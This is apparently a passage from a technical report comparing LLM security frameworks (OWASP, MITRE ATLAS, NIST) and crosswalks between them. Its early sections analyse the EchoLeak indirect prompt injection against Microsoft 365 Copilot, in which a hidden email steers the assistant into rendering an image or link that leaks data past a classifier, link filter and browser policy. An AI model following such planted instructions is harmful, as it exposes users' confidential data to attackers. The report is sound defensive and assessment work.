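AML.T0077 matches most closely, since MITRE's definition describes an image that loads without a click and carries private data to the attacker's server. AML.T0067 matches least closely, because its definition covers making an answer look trustworthy but doesn't specifically mention leaving out a source.

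The last two steps are the best places to block the attack, because a block there works whatever the model has written. Earlier blocks depend on recognising a malicious instruction or on the model ignoring it. The model can't be relied on to ignore it because, as *From Models to Services* notes, the model has no point at which to enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

Reddy and Gujral compared eight defences with the stages of the attack. They expect four to stop the automatic leak: a list of permitted addresses, a strict browser policy, a proxy that loads only signed images, and human review of outside content. They expect the other four to fail against it, including separating outside text from trusted text and restricting answers to internal sources by default. These are predictions. One passage refers to "our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. *From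 Models to Services* found a similar gap in testing across the field, with researchers evaluating defences on production services less than half as often as they evaluate attacks.

Reddy and Gujral's predictions also conflict with their own text, where they argue that separating outside text could have blocked EchoLeak and that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from strangers to answer internal questions. Their second argument is more convincing, because the model can't follow instructions in a malicious email that never enters its context. Labelling the email as untrusted is weaker, because the model may follow the instructions anyway. Their prediction for permitted addresses also needs a condition, since Microsoft already had a list of permitted addresses and the attack used one of them.

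Blocking images would not have stopped an intermediate form of the attack that Reddy and Gujral describe, in which the answer contained an ordinary link and the data leaked if the employee clicked it. A complete fix therefore had to cover links as well as images.

As with the hidden email at the engineering firm, detection helps mainly before the employee asks a question, because the data leaves as soon as the answer appears. The customer's network logs might not help much afterwards, because the request first went to a legitimate Microsoft address.

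EchoLeak also shows a limit of the OpenClaw chokepoints. Requiring approval for outgoing mail, a sensible control at the engineering firm, would not have prevented the data theft because Copilot never sent an email. The chat window sent the data while displaying the answer. A red team that examined only the agent's tools would have missed this route.

A test plan limited to techniques that MITRE grades as realized would have missed even more. Of the seven techniques in the table, only prompt crafting has that grade. MITRE grades prompt injection in general as realized, but indirect injection only as demonstrated. The attacker crafts the prompt outside the victim's systems, so the plan would have left out every step that takes place inside them.

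### What supplier and customer should have done

Reddy and Gujral mapped the steps to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. For example, they paired retrieval with least privilege (AC-6), and the steps where data leaves with information flow (AC-4) and boundary protection (SC-7). They did not use the AI RMF, so the mapping to its outcomes here is also new.

Microsoft's most important decision was whether Copilot should, by default, combine strangers' email with internal documents in one answer. This falls under Manage 1.1, on whether to proceed with deployment, and Map 1.5, on how much risk to tolerate. Windows Central reports that the default configuration left users exposed. Microsoft had to weigh the risk against a real benefit, because a more cautious default would have made Copilot less useful to anyone who wanted an answer drawn from both a supplier's email and the firm's own plans.

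Microsoft also needed to test the safeguards together. A team that checked the classifier, the link filter and the browser rule separately could have found each one reasonable and missed the route through all three. Measure 2.7, on evaluating security, covers such a test but does not explicitly require testers to combine attacks. Documenting the controls for each component under Map 4.2 might have drawn attention to the approved service that fetched other addresses.

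Once Copilot was in use, Microsoft's tasks included watching for unusual requests from the chat window (Manage 4.1, on monitoring after deployment), informing the people affected by incidents (Manage 4.3) and looking for other flaws of the same kind. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a later attack on Copilot, SearchLeak, that again sent data out through an approved Microsoft service. Outsiders can judge only these results. Microsoft may have chosen the default carefully, tested it at length and still missed the combination.

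The customer had far fewer options. *From Models to Services* divides a rented AI service into five layers, one of which assembles the context. The engineering firm's developers run that layer and can change what it includes, while a Copilot customer leaves it to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches apparently introduced options to exclude outside communications from Copilot's context, so customers may not have had that choice before the patches.

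A customer could still decide which staff needed Copilot and which files they could open, since an employee's Copilot could leak only what that employee could read. These decisions fall under Govern 6.1, on policies for third-party risk. The contract could also specify how soon Microsoft must report a serious flaw and what logs it must provide. Govern 6.2, on failures in third-party systems, covers a plan for working without Copilot, and Manage 2.4 covers who may switch it off.

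As a test, the customer could send its own staff an email containing a harmless instruction, such as ending every answer with a particular word, and then ask Copilot routine questions. If the word appeared, the customer would know that outside text could control the answers. If it didn't, the customer would learn little, because Microsoft's classifier might catch a simple test and miss a carefully written attack.

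Monitoring would consist mostly of reading Copilot's logs and Microsoft's advisories. The advisory for EchoLeak came after the fix, so a customer could respond by searching old logs but could not protect itself in time. In its advisory for another Copilot flaw, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, the Microsoft Security Response Center likewise tells customers that they need to take no action. A customer that never has to act can easily forget to record that it was exposed. The customer should state under Manage 1.4, which covers documenting remaining risks, that it relies on Microsoft to find and repair such flaws.

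### The findings side by side

All classifications in this table are new, except that MITRE itself lists EchoLeak as a case study.

| Framework | Finding | Main action | What only this view revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10, 2026 edition | LLM01, LLM02 and LLM10 apply; LLM03, LLM04 and LLM09 are arguable | Developers treat retrieved text and the model's output as untrusted | One leak combines design weaknesses that developers usually fix separately, and each has established remedies |
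| MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 release | Seven steps, six of them inside systems that a defender can monitor or change | Defenders scan stored mail and block the image request | The order of the attack, the concealed source, and the waiting period in which a scan could find the email |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Gaps to examine under Measure 2.7, Map 4.2, Manage 1.1 and Govern 6 | Microsoft reviews the default and tests the whole chain; customers set terms for notice and logs | Customers carried a risk that they could neither see nor repair, and someone had to decide whether to accept it |

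The OWASP row adds the least information about EchoLeak itself, because ATLAS also covers the injection and the image request, and in more detail. The OWASP list is more useful for turning the incident into general advice, because a developer who follows its guidance on output handling will also block routes for leaking data that no attacker has tried yet.

### What each view would miss on its own

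An assessor who used only the OWASP list would report a critical prompt injection that leads to disclosure through unsafe handling of output, and the developers could act on that. But if the assessor had worked in January 2025, before Aim's report, and had only checked for a safeguard against each entry, they could have marked all three entries as covered even though the attack worked. Microsoft had a classifier for injected instructions, and a link filter and browser rule that guarded against dangerous output and helped to prevent disclosure.

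With ATLAS alone, the assessor would produce a much better account of the attack and a list of places to interrupt it. The assessor might recommend the image block without asking whether Copilot should read mail from strangers by default. Since ATLAS does not assign responsibility, the assessor might also give a customer recommendations that only Microsoft could carry out, such as changing the browser rule or the approved addresses.

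An assessment based only on the NIST framework would probably put the missing contract terms, the unclear ownership and the untested default at the top of its findings. It could recommend red-teaming under Measure 2.7 without leading anyone to test whether a displayed answer can send data out. A customer might satisfy much of the framework by documenting its reliance on Microsoft without making its data any safer that spring.

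Using all three views would have given the assessor more places to look, but it would not have guaranteed that they would find the vulnerability. Aim's researchers had to get around three particular safeguards, and no risk-list entry, attacker technique or governance outcome describes how to do that. The three views could have led the assessor to test the route from an email to an outside server, but finding the vulnerability would then have depended on the testers' skill and time.

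### The effect of hindsight

An assessor could not have classified the attack chain in this much detail in January 2025, when Aim found EchoLeak. According to the creation dates in MITRE's data, only one of the seven techniques in the table, indirect prompt injection, existed then. MITRE had added three more by the public disclosure in June, and it added the other three between September 2025 and January 2026. The assessor could still have recorded the theft under an older, broader technique, LLM data leakage (AML.T0057).

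The broader frameworks covered this kind of attack earlier. The OWASP edition current in January 2025 had entries for prompt injection, information disclosure and output handling. NIST had already published Measure 2.7 and the Generative AI Profile, which covers indirect prompt injection. Broad categories were more likely to include the new attack but gave less help in finding it.

EchoLeak is also only one incident, and it suits this comparison unusually well. It had an attacker, a clear sequence of events and a well-documented product, all of which favour ATLAS. If a model had invented a delivery date, with no attacker involved, the ATLAS row would have been empty. Other assessors might also classify EchoLeak differently, as Reddy and Gujral did when they included excessive agency. A fairer test would give each team a different framework and the same unfamiliar system with an unpublished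 flaw, then compare their findings.

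## NIST's method for stating how two frameworks relate

OWASP's LLM10:2026 (improper output handling) is much broader than AML.T0077, the ATLAS technique for the image request in EchoLeak, but a table that only paired the two would not show this. Scarfone and colleagues wrote NIST IR 8477 (February 2024) so that mappings would record this kind of information.

In NIST's method, the mapper writes down what the mapping is for, chooses a style of relationship, and then compares the items pair by pair. NIST requires this method for mappings submitted to its public catalogue, and others can use it for any two documents.

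### Stating the purpose first

Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to record five assumptions: who will use the mapping, why they need it, what kinds of items it connects, in which direction it runs, and how exhaustive it is. The engineering firm could state most of these in one sentence, such as "Our developers need to know which ATLAS techniques to try when they test the assistant for each OWASP entry."

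A different purpose would produce different pairs from the same documents. The developers could leave out AML.T0065, prompt crafting, because the attacker does it outside the firm's systems, but a red team planning a realistic attack would want to include it.

Readers need the statement about exhaustiveness to interpret a missing pair. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships in most cases, because a table that includes every tenuous one becomes too long to be useful. Two items with no link in a table limited to the strongest relationships may still be weakly related.

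Mappers should also give a reason for each relationship, so that other experts can check it. Before mapping everything, they should show colleagues a representative sample, which helps catch personal bias and inconsistency while changes are still easy to make.

NIST's catalogue does not fully enforce this advice. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024), which contains the submission rules, makes the fields for purpose and audience optional. Submitters do state whether a mapping is "comprehensive", meaning that it maps every item of the outside document to the NIST one. A mapping could meet this definition even if every item overlapped only slightly with its NIST counterpart.

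### Four styles of relationship

The simplest style is the concept crosswalk, which lists pairs of related items without describing the relationship. It suits mappers with little time, or a group that wants to agree on which items are related before discussing how. Readers must rely on the statement of purpose alone to understand what a pair means.

A supportive mapping states how one item helps to achieve another. The mapper can add that the supporting item is an example of how to achieve the other (one way among others), is integral to it (a necessary component) or precedes it (a prerequisite). Other labels in this style mark items as identical in wording, equivalent in meaning, contrary to each other or unrelated.

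A set-theory mapping treats each item as a collection of content. Two items can be equal, one can be a subset or superset of the other, they can intersect, or they can have no relationship. Intersecting items share some content, but each also contains something the other lacks. The mapper must say whether the comparison is syntactic (about wording), semantic (about meaning) or functional (about the results of carrying the items out).

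The relationship between two items can depend on whether their wording or their meaning is compared. Two NIST outcomes on managing credentials are almost identical, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". Their wording only intersects, but their meaning is equal if both documents use the two words for the same people.

A structural mapping records which items are parents and children in a hierarchy, usually within one document. Scarfone and colleagues call it fully objective because it copies a structure that already exists. The mapping doesn't show whether a child is required or optional for achieving its parent.

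The table applies each style to prompt injection. The example pairings are not from NIST. They use the 2026 OWASP list, the July 2026 release of ATLAS and version 1.0 of the AI RMF.

| Style | Statement | What it records | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | LLM01:2026 and AML.T0051 (LLM prompt injection) | The two are related | How they are related |
| Supportive | Testing for LLM01:2026 supports Measure 2.7 (example of) | The tests help to achieve the outcome, but there are other ways | How much of the outcome the tests leave undone |
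| Set theory | AML.T0051 is a subset of LLM01:2026 (semantic) | The OWASP entry is broader | What the extra content is |
| Structural | AML.T0051 is the parent of AML.T0051.001 (indirect injection) | Where MITRE files indirect injection | Any connection with OWASP or NIST |

The set-theory row depends on how OWASP and MITRE define prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP includes input from legitimate users as well as attackers, while MITRE describes prompts that an adversary injects. If an employee pastes in a contract and a clause unintentionally diverts the assistant from its task, the accident falls under LLM01:2026 but isn't an ATLAS technique.

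Another mapper could reasonably disagree, because OWASP's definition requires the model's behaviour to change, whereas a red team might record a failed attempt as a use of AML.T0051. If failed attempts count, each item includes something the other lacks, so they intersect. The mapper could add a one-line reason to show which interpretation they chose.

The supportive row uses tests for LLM01:2026 instead of the entry itself, because this style concerns things that people want to achieve, and prompt injection is not one of them. The label in brackets depends on the mapping's purpose. "Example of" is right in general because Measure 2.7 applies to every kind of AI system, including image classifiers, for which such tests would be pointless. In a mapping only for LLM assistants, "integral to" would be easy to defend.

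None of the four styles has a label for "exploits" or "mitigates". Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not let someone studying a particular technology map its components to threats and countermeasures. This is a considerable gap for LLM security, where assessors mostly want to know which control counters which attack. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that people who need a custom style contact NIST first.

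The gap also affects conversion between styles. Deleting the descriptions turns any mapping into a crosswalk, and most set-theory relationships convert automatically into supportive ones. For example, "subset of" becomes "supports (integral to)". For the prompt injection pair, this rule would produce the statement that AML.T0051 is integral to achieving LLM01:2026, which might be useful to an attacker but not to the firm. "Intersects with" does not convert automatically, because an overlap doesn't show how one item helps the other.

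### How a chain of mappings loses coverage

Let A, B and C be items from three frameworks, and let each number stand for one piece of content, such as a particular test:

- A = {1, 2, 3, 4}
- B = {3, 4, 5, 6}
- C = {5, 6, 7}

The coverage of A by B is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of pieces in A:

coverage of A by B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

A and B share pieces 3 and 4, so B covers two of A's four pieces, or 50%. A crosswalk would still show A as "mapped", and a reader could easily overlook the other two.

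B and C share pieces 5 and 6, so C covers 50% of B. A and C share no pieces, so C covers none of A. Someone who joins a table mapping A to B with a table mapping B to C might wrongly conclude that C addresses part of A.

Multiplying the two percentages would give 25%, which is also wrong. If C were {1, 2, 3, 4} instead, it would still cover 50% of B but all of A. Given only the two percentages, C's coverage of A could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. To find the true figure, the assessor has to know which pieces overlap.

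A and C are certain to overlap only if their shares of B add up to more than 100%. If A covers 80% of B and C covers 70%, at least 50% of B must lie in both.

Measure 2.7 is an example of how this can go wrong in an LLM assessment. NIST's suggested red-teaming action for this outcome names both prompt injection and model extraction, so a crosswalk could reasonably link Measure 2.7 to LLM01:2026 and to the ATLAS technique for extracting a model through its query interface. Joining the links would pair prompt injection with model extraction, but sending the firm's assistant a thousand emails with hidden instructions could reveal nothing about whether someone can copy the model. Because so many items relate to broad outcomes, these outcomes are the most convenient middle step but also the least informative.

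### Which relationships survive chaining

Set-theory mappings make some chains safe. The table shows what follows for A and C from their relationships to B.

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relationship | A has that relationship to C |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Superset | Superset | A is a superset of C |
| Subset | No relationship | A and C share nothing |
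| Intersects | Subset | A and C share something, but the amount is unknown |
| Subset | Superset | They may share everything or nothing |
| Subset | Intersects | C may cover all of A or none of it |
| Intersects | Intersects | They may share everything or nothing |

The Measure 2.7 example is the subset–superset case, because tests for prompt injection and tests for model extraction both fall within a security evaluation but need not overlap. The numbered example fits the last row.

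The mappings from AML.T0051.001 to AML.T0051 and from AML.T0051 to LLM01:2026 can be chained safely. Indirect injection (AML.T0051.001) is part of the ATLAS technique (AML.T0051), which on the semantic reading is part of the OWASP entry (LLM01:2026), so indirect injection must be part of that entry too.

Percentages do multiply in a chain of subsets like this one. If indirect injection made up a third of the technique's content, and the technique made up three quarters of the content of LLM01:2026, indirect injection would cover a quarter of that entry. A report on indirect injection tests belongs under the entry, but those tests would leave most of it untested.

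Even a safe chain holds only if both mappings use the same edition of B and the same basis for comparison. If A and B have equal wording, and B and C have the same effect when carried out, nothing certain follows about A and C. NIST's scheme also does not require "equal" items to be identical, so small differences may add up over a long chain.

Supportive relationships are riskier to chain together, because an item "supports" another even if it helps to achieve only part of it. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way as B supports C. Necessity does carry over, at least in logic. If a firm needs logs to investigate an incident, and needs the investigation to write its incident report, then it needs logs to write the report. But "example of" doesn't carry over, since an example of how to achieve one part of an outcome may be irrelevant to the part that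 matters for the next step.

### Helping with a risk is not removing it

A control described as helping with a risk may also address only part of it, which readers can easily miss. Excessive agency (LLM03:2026) can come from too many tools, too many permissions or too much independence, and the least-privilege control AC-6 mainly addresses permissions. An assistant with exactly the permissions it needs can still send an email without asking anyone, so AC-6 reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

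AC-6 addresses more than excessive agency because it also limits what employees and ordinary programs can do. If the firm removed its assistant, LLM03:2026 would no longer apply, but the firm would still need AC-6.

The coverage formula gives a different answer in each direction. In the numbered example, B and C share two pieces, so B covers two thirds of C, but C covers only half of B. A coverage figure is therefore ambiguous unless its author says which item is being covered.

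Scarfone and colleagues consider it often unnecessary to state a mapping's direction, because many mappings have an obvious one. For example, AC-6 clearly helps with excessive agency and not the reverse, but the word "supports" doesn't indicate how much of the risk remains. They also advise checking each pair in the opposite direction, which can reveal relationships that the mapper missed.

### AppSec Core as an alternative to tables

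Mapping every pair of *n* frameworks directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, so the 31 sources that Farinha examined would need 465. Mapping each source to one common model would take only 31. The common model requires fewer tables once there are four or more frameworks, since three frameworks need three tables either way.

Farinha's common model, AppSec Core (November 2026), is an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of thing in a subject and the relations allowed between them. It has 75 control objectives, 69 practices, 58 mechanisms and 57 artefacts. For example, one objective is that a team can trace the outside software it depends on. Its practice is to generate a list of components with every build, its mechanism is the tool that generates the list, and its artefact is the finished list.

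Each element belongs to exactly one of ten domains, and each objective needs at least one practice and one mechanism. Software can check these rules and reject a version that breaks them, which is difficult with an ordinary table. A developer who retrieves everything in a domain also gets the same results every time.

#### What a link means

Farinha calls a link strong if a source item has the same content as the objective. A link is bounded if the item has only part of that content, or has a narrower or wider scope. "Bounded" therefore combines relationships that NIST would separate into subset, superset and intersects, so readers can't tell from the label whether it is safe to chain through the link.

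A link's meaning also depends on the source. A requirement in a testing standard maps to the objective it states, whereas a weakness maps to the objective whose controls prevent it. Farinha therefore says that the links are not meant as a crosswalk between the sources. Two items linked to the same objective may share nothing, just as A and C share nothing even though both overlap with B.

#### How well the mappings hold up

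Farinha mapped 20 technical sources row by row. Excluding headings, 2,458 of 3,247 rows (75.7%) fit the model, and Farinha classed the other 789 as out of scope. The proportion varied widely between sources. In the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software flaws, 256 of 400 rows were out of scope, including many about memory safety and general code quality.

A new objective normally needs support from at least three independent sources, and a new domain from at least four. Under this rule, Farinha admitted three sets of changes and added no domain. This suggests that the model's structure is stable, but the evidence is weakened because the person who built the model also decided what fell outside it and which sources counted as independent.

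To test whether the links are right, Farinha used published references from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. If NIST pairs one of its tasks with an item in another standard, both should map to the same objective in AppSec Core. The main objective matched in 42.8% of 138 such pairs, against 8.7% when Farinha shuffled the items at random, so the links clearly contain real information. NIST's references are only a concept crosswalk, so some mismatches may not be errors. However, Farinha had used an earlier run of this test to fix some mappings, which makes the result less independent.

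Farinha also corrected some of the project's earlier results. A program had linked items to the model by text similarity, and two comparisons with outside references had found 100% and 97.46% agreement. Random pairs scored 98.2% and 97.3% on the same measure. It counted two items as agreeing if any of their links shared a domain, and each item's links covered about half of the ten domains. Two random sets of five domains drawn from ten share at least one in 251 of 252 cases, so almost any pair would have passed.

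In a more useful comparison, Farinha checked 30 individual links from each set and judged 63% of the program's links to objectives to be wrong, against 17% of the curated ones. Because the samples are small, the true error rate for the curated links could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 35%. Nobody else has reviewed the mappings, and about half of the mapped rows in the technical sources inherited their link from a parent or section instead of being mapped individually.

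#### Whether the model helps developers

In a separate study, Farinha gave an AI coding agent security requirements derived from AppSec Core and the manual behind it. The agent's code passed 93.0% of security tests, up from 77.4%. On a second benchmark, 65% of the working programs it wrote from an ordinary prompt resisted every attack, compared with 86% when it was given the requirements and 85% when the prompt named the relevant weaknesses in advance.

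These improvements are large, but they measure the value of telling a code generator what to secure. A good checklist without links to outside standards might have done as well, so the study provides little evidence about whether the mappings are correct.

Selecting the right requirements is also harder than storing them. When Farinha asked the system which requirements applied to adding an ordinary software package, it returned 32. Four of them concerned AI models and their providers, because the system selects whole chapters of the manual.

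#### What it offers an LLM assessment

AppSec Core has no curated mappings for ATLAS, the OWASP LLM list or the NIST AI RMF. Farinha compared these and two other AI sources with AppSec Core using only text similarity, the method that had a 63% error rate in the spot check. Of the five sources' 404 items, 66.1% had at least one link, below the 70% target Farinha had set beforehand. Several language models reviewed the remaining 137 items. Farinha corrected their results and concluded that all 137 could fit within existing AppSec Core elements.

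The engineering firm could still use the model as a detailed list of what its developers should build and what evidence they should keep. But to find out how LLM01:2026 relates to Measure 2.7, it would have to compare the two texts itself or rely on someone else's crosswalk.

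## Published crosswalks and who has checked them

The engineering firm can use a crosswalk to look up how LLM01:2026 relates to Measure 2.7. In 2026 OWASP published three crosswalks that connect its lists to other frameworks, and several companies offer others. A crosswalk saves time only if its links are right, so anyone using one needs to know how the mappers chose the links and whether anybody else has checked them.

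### Appendix A of the OWASP list

Appendix A of the 2026 OWASP list is the crosswalk most developers will see first. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP mapped the ten risks to nine outside frameworks and taxonomies, including ATLAS and ATT&CK. OWASP (2026) also names NIST, its own Agentic Top 10 and MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE).

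In the 2025 edition, such links appeared under the entries. The prompt injection entry, for example, linked to the ATLAS items for direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). A single appendix is easier to update and lets readers compare entries, but a developer who reads only the prompt injection entry no longer sees the ATLAS techniques.

The entries in a single row of such an appendix can be related in very different ways. The table below gives an example for improper output handling (LLM10:2026). Its pairings are based on comparing the definitions, and OWASP's may differ.

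| Framework | Related item | Relationship to LLM10:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping of output | A cause: the application passes on the model's text without making it safe for its destination |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0077, LLM response rendering | A method of attack: the chat window loads an image and leaks data |
| MITRE ATT&CK | T1059, command and scripting interpreter | A next step: the attacker runs commands through the model's output |
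| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | ASI05, unexpected code execution | A consequence when an agent runs what the model writes |
| NIST AI RMF | Measure 2.7, security and resilience | An outcome that tests of output handling help to achieve |

Without the last column, a developer could reasonably assume that fixing CWE-116 deals with the whole entry. That fix would stop the chat window from running a script the model had written, but it wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because a correctly encoded web address still leads to the attacker's server. An auditor could make a similar mistake with Measure 2.7 by accepting a test of output handling as an evaluation of the whole system's security.

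The OWASP GenAI Security Project credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the 2026 edition. That is a good reason to take its descriptions of the risks seriously, but someone who helped write an entry has not necessarily checked that entry's links to nine other documents. Few people know all nine well. The appendix has 90 combinations of ten entries and nine frameworks, so one specialist per framework would have only ten to check.

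### OWASP's larger crosswalk

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and several standards from NIST and ISO. OWASP suggests using it to find the controls for a particular risk, look for gaps in coverage, and turn OWASP's advice into a compliance programme.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* names Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who leads OWASP's work on data security for generative AI, as its creator and leader. According to its documentation, an earlier release, version 2.0.0, covered 41 entries: ten from the 2025 LLM list, ten from the Agentic list and 21 from a list of data security risks. The mappings are in 67 text files, normally one for each pairing of a list with a framework, and new contributors follow a common template. A program converts the files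 into structured data, which other programs use to generate gap reports that compliance software can import. A mistake in one file can therefore end up in a firm's audit records, where nobody can see which contributor made it.

Every file is supposed to show which controls from a framework address a given vulnerability. This works for ISO/IEC 27001, an information security management standard that includes a list of controls. It works badly for ATLAS, because most items in ATLAS are things attackers do. A red team can use a file that links prompt injection to AML.T0051 to decide what to try, but AML.T0051 doesn't address prompt injection the way a control does. The same problem affects CWE, which lists weaknesses.

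The documentation also has a table showing which of 20 frameworks the project has mapped to each of three lists. All 60 cells contain a tick. A tick means that a mapping exists, so the table cannot help anyone decide which framework deals best with the risks of agents.

#### What the automatic checks can find

A validator program checks each proposed change for missing sections, broken links and wrong counts, but the page describing these checks gives the number of frameworks as 17, 20 and 23 in different places. Some of the difference is harmless, because the files map 21 frameworks to all three lists and three others to only one or two.

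Checks of this kind cannot show whether a control reduces a risk, and they can miss a wrong reference if the cited item exists. For example, the documentation describes one mapping for agents as covering Articles 14, 15 and 52 of the EU AI Act. Article 14 is about human oversight and Article 15 includes cybersecurity, but Article 52 of the final Act sets out how providers notify the European Commission about the most capable general-purpose models. The reference probably comes from the 2021 draft, where Article 52 contained the transparency duties, which fit much better with the other two subjects. Those duties are now in Article 50. A link checker would accept the reference because the final Act also has an Article 52.

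GenAI Security Crosswalk's *Security Policy* treats inaccurate mappings, such as incorrect citations of the EU AI Act, as security problems that people should report. This is sensible, but it relies on users who know the other framework well enough to notice mistakes. A firm that uses a crosswalk because it doesn't know the EU AI Act is unlikely to notice them.

#### How many mappings somebody has reviewed

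OWASP's page for the September release gives the number of vulnerabilities, lists and frameworks, but not how many mappings a named reviewer has approved. If every framework applied to every vulnerability, there would be 51 × 25 = 1,275 combinations to check, many with several controls. At ten minutes each, this would take one reviewer about 212 hours, or more than five working weeks, and the reviewer would have to start again whenever a framework changed. An assessor should treat a mapping as a contributor's proposal until a reviewer's name appears beside it.

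The security company Glexia links publicly known vulnerabilities to ATT&CK techniques. Its *Reviewed CVE to MITRE ATT&CK mappings* contains only official mappings and those that a named reviewer has verified. Each row includes the reasoning, evidence and time of review where applicable. Glexia keeps inferred mappings private. A missing row may mean only that nobody has reviewed that mapping yet, and Glexia warns users not to treat it as proof that the vulnerability and technique are unrelated.

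OWASP's larger crosswalk is more useful for a first search because it covers many more frameworks than one team could review quickly. The engineering firm could look up prompt injection, read the suggested ISO/IEC 27001 controls and check each one against the standard. Copying the list into an audit report without that check would be unwise.

The project also offers a web application, advertised as scoring an organisation's coverage in 60 seconds. Users select the frameworks they implement, and the application shows the gaps. They can then upload results from testing tools to validate the score. Without those results, the score depends on what each user counts as implementing a framework. A firm that has adopted an access policy under ISO/IEC 27001 but never applied it to its assistant's mail tool could get the same score as a firm that has restricted the tool.

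### Mapping AIUC-1 in both directions

The third crosswalk is smaller and includes a more thorough search for missing safeguards. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, and companies can be certified as meeting it. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published in May, maps the standard to the Agentic Top 10 in both directions. Companies that use AIUC-1 can see which risks a requirement helps with, and readers of the OWASP list can look for requirements that address a given risk.

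Mapping in the second direction helps because it makes the mapper ask a different question. Sorting the existing table by its other column only produces the same pairs.

Suppose a standard for agents requires firms to limit each agent's tools and log every tool call. A mapper who starts from these requirements looks for a risk that each one helps prevent. Both help prevent tool misuse, so the mapper links both to that risk and the table has no blanks.

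A mapper who starts from tool misuse has to ask what would prevent it and whether these two requirements are enough. At the engineering firm, the assistant has permission to use the mail tool and the firm logs every message, but the tool accepts any address and any attachment. Neither requirement covers that, so the mapper finds a gap even though the risk was already linked to both.

OWASP's gap analysis identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, and its summary names five of them. The right-hand column gives an example of what a requirement in each area could mean for the company assistant.

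| Gap area in AIUC-1 | Possible requirement for the company assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | The assistant has its own account, so that logs distinguish its actions from the employee's |
| Runtime containment | Software outside the model can stop the assistant in the middle of a task |
| Architectural monitoring | The firm notices when someone connects the assistant to a new tool or another agent |
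| Supply chain attestation | Each outside component comes with signed evidence of who built it and from what |
| Schema controls | The mail tool accepts only requests in a fixed form, with a recipient from the firm's address book |

Several of these five areas concern the software around the model, where the OWASP list and the OpenClaw cases also suggest putting controls. A customer whose supplier holds an AIUC-1 certificate should therefore ask about each area separately, unless a later version of the standard covers them. Asking only whether someone has mapped AIUC-1 to the Agentic list would not reveal them, and OWASP's larger crosswalk also has a tick for that pair.

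OWASP is judging another organisation's standard against its own list, so even mapping in both directions would not reveal a risk missing from both documents. An AIUC-1 requirement without a matching OWASP risk is also harder to interpret. It might reveal an omission from the Agentic list, or it might be left out only because the list is deliberately limited to ten risks.

### How far two mappers agree

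One way to check a crosswalk is to compare it with someone else's. Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* recommends this for mappings produced by an LLM, because links are more likely to be right if independent methods lead to the same ones. It calls this test convergent validity. The test only works if the methods are independent, since a model trained on a published crosswalk may repeat its mistakes.

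CWE suits such a comparison because its entries are narrow and have stable numbers. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security and LLMs, link nine of the ten entries in the 2025 OWASP list to CWE numbers. They searched MITRE's catalogue by hierarchy, keywords and filters, then judged each candidate by its description, consequences and the context in which it occurs. They also grouped the weaknesses into familiar classes of web attack to learn how LLMs change those attacks.

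Anyone comparing their links with Appendix A has to convert the 2025 codes to 2026 codes first. Otherwise the mappers would seem to disagree even if they had made the same choices.

A second mapping, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 vs OWASP Top 10:2025*, connects the 2025 LLM list to OWASP's older list for web applications. It comes from TheArtOfService, a company that sells compliance data. It doesn't use CWE numbers, but OWASP groups CWE weaknesses under its web categories, so the two mappings can be compared by subject. The table shows both, with TheArtOfService's category names slightly shortened.

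| Entry | 2025 code | 2026 code | CWE links in Singh and colleagues | Web categories in TheArtOfService |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | 79, 89, 94, 77 (injection into web pages, databases, code and commands); 1427 (injection into LLM prompts) | Access control; cryptographic failures; outdated components; authentication |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | 200 (exposure of sensitive information) | Cryptographic failures; authentication |
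| Supply chain | LLM03 | LLM04 | 829, 494 (untrusted code, unchecked downloads) | Injection |
| Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | 345, 347 (unverified data and signatures) | None shown |
| Improper output handling | LLM05 | LLM10 | 116 (faulty encoding); 502 (unsafe loading of stored data) | Access control; outdated components |
| Excessive agency | LLM06 | LLM03 | 862, 306 (missing authorisation and authentication) | Access control; outdated components |
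| System prompt leakage (now hidden context exposure) | LLM07 | LLM08 | 200 (exposure of sensitive information) | Same four as prompt injection |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08 | LLM09 | 203, 208 (leaks through differences in responses or timing) | Injection |
| Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM07 | None | Access control; outdated components |
| Unbounded consumption | LLM10 | LLM06 | 400, 834 (uncontrolled use of resources, excessive repetition) | Access control; outdated components |

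The two mappings agree reasonably well on excessive agency, where both include access control. They disagree completely on prompt injection, which Singh and colleagues link to five kinds of injection, while TheArtOfService links it to four web categories, none of which is injection. TheArtOfService instead uses the injection category for supply chain and embedding weaknesses.

A labelling error is probably part of the explanation. In OWASP's 2025 web list, A03 is software supply chain failures and injection is A05, but TheArtOfService labels A03:2025 "Injection Including Cross-Site Scripting", which resembles A03's name in the 2021 edition. Its link for supply chain is therefore excellent if the code is right, but makes no sense if the name is. It also gives "outdated components" the code A06:2025, which is really insecure design, a much more plausible match for excessive agency. A reader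 can't tell whether the mapper meant the codes or the names.

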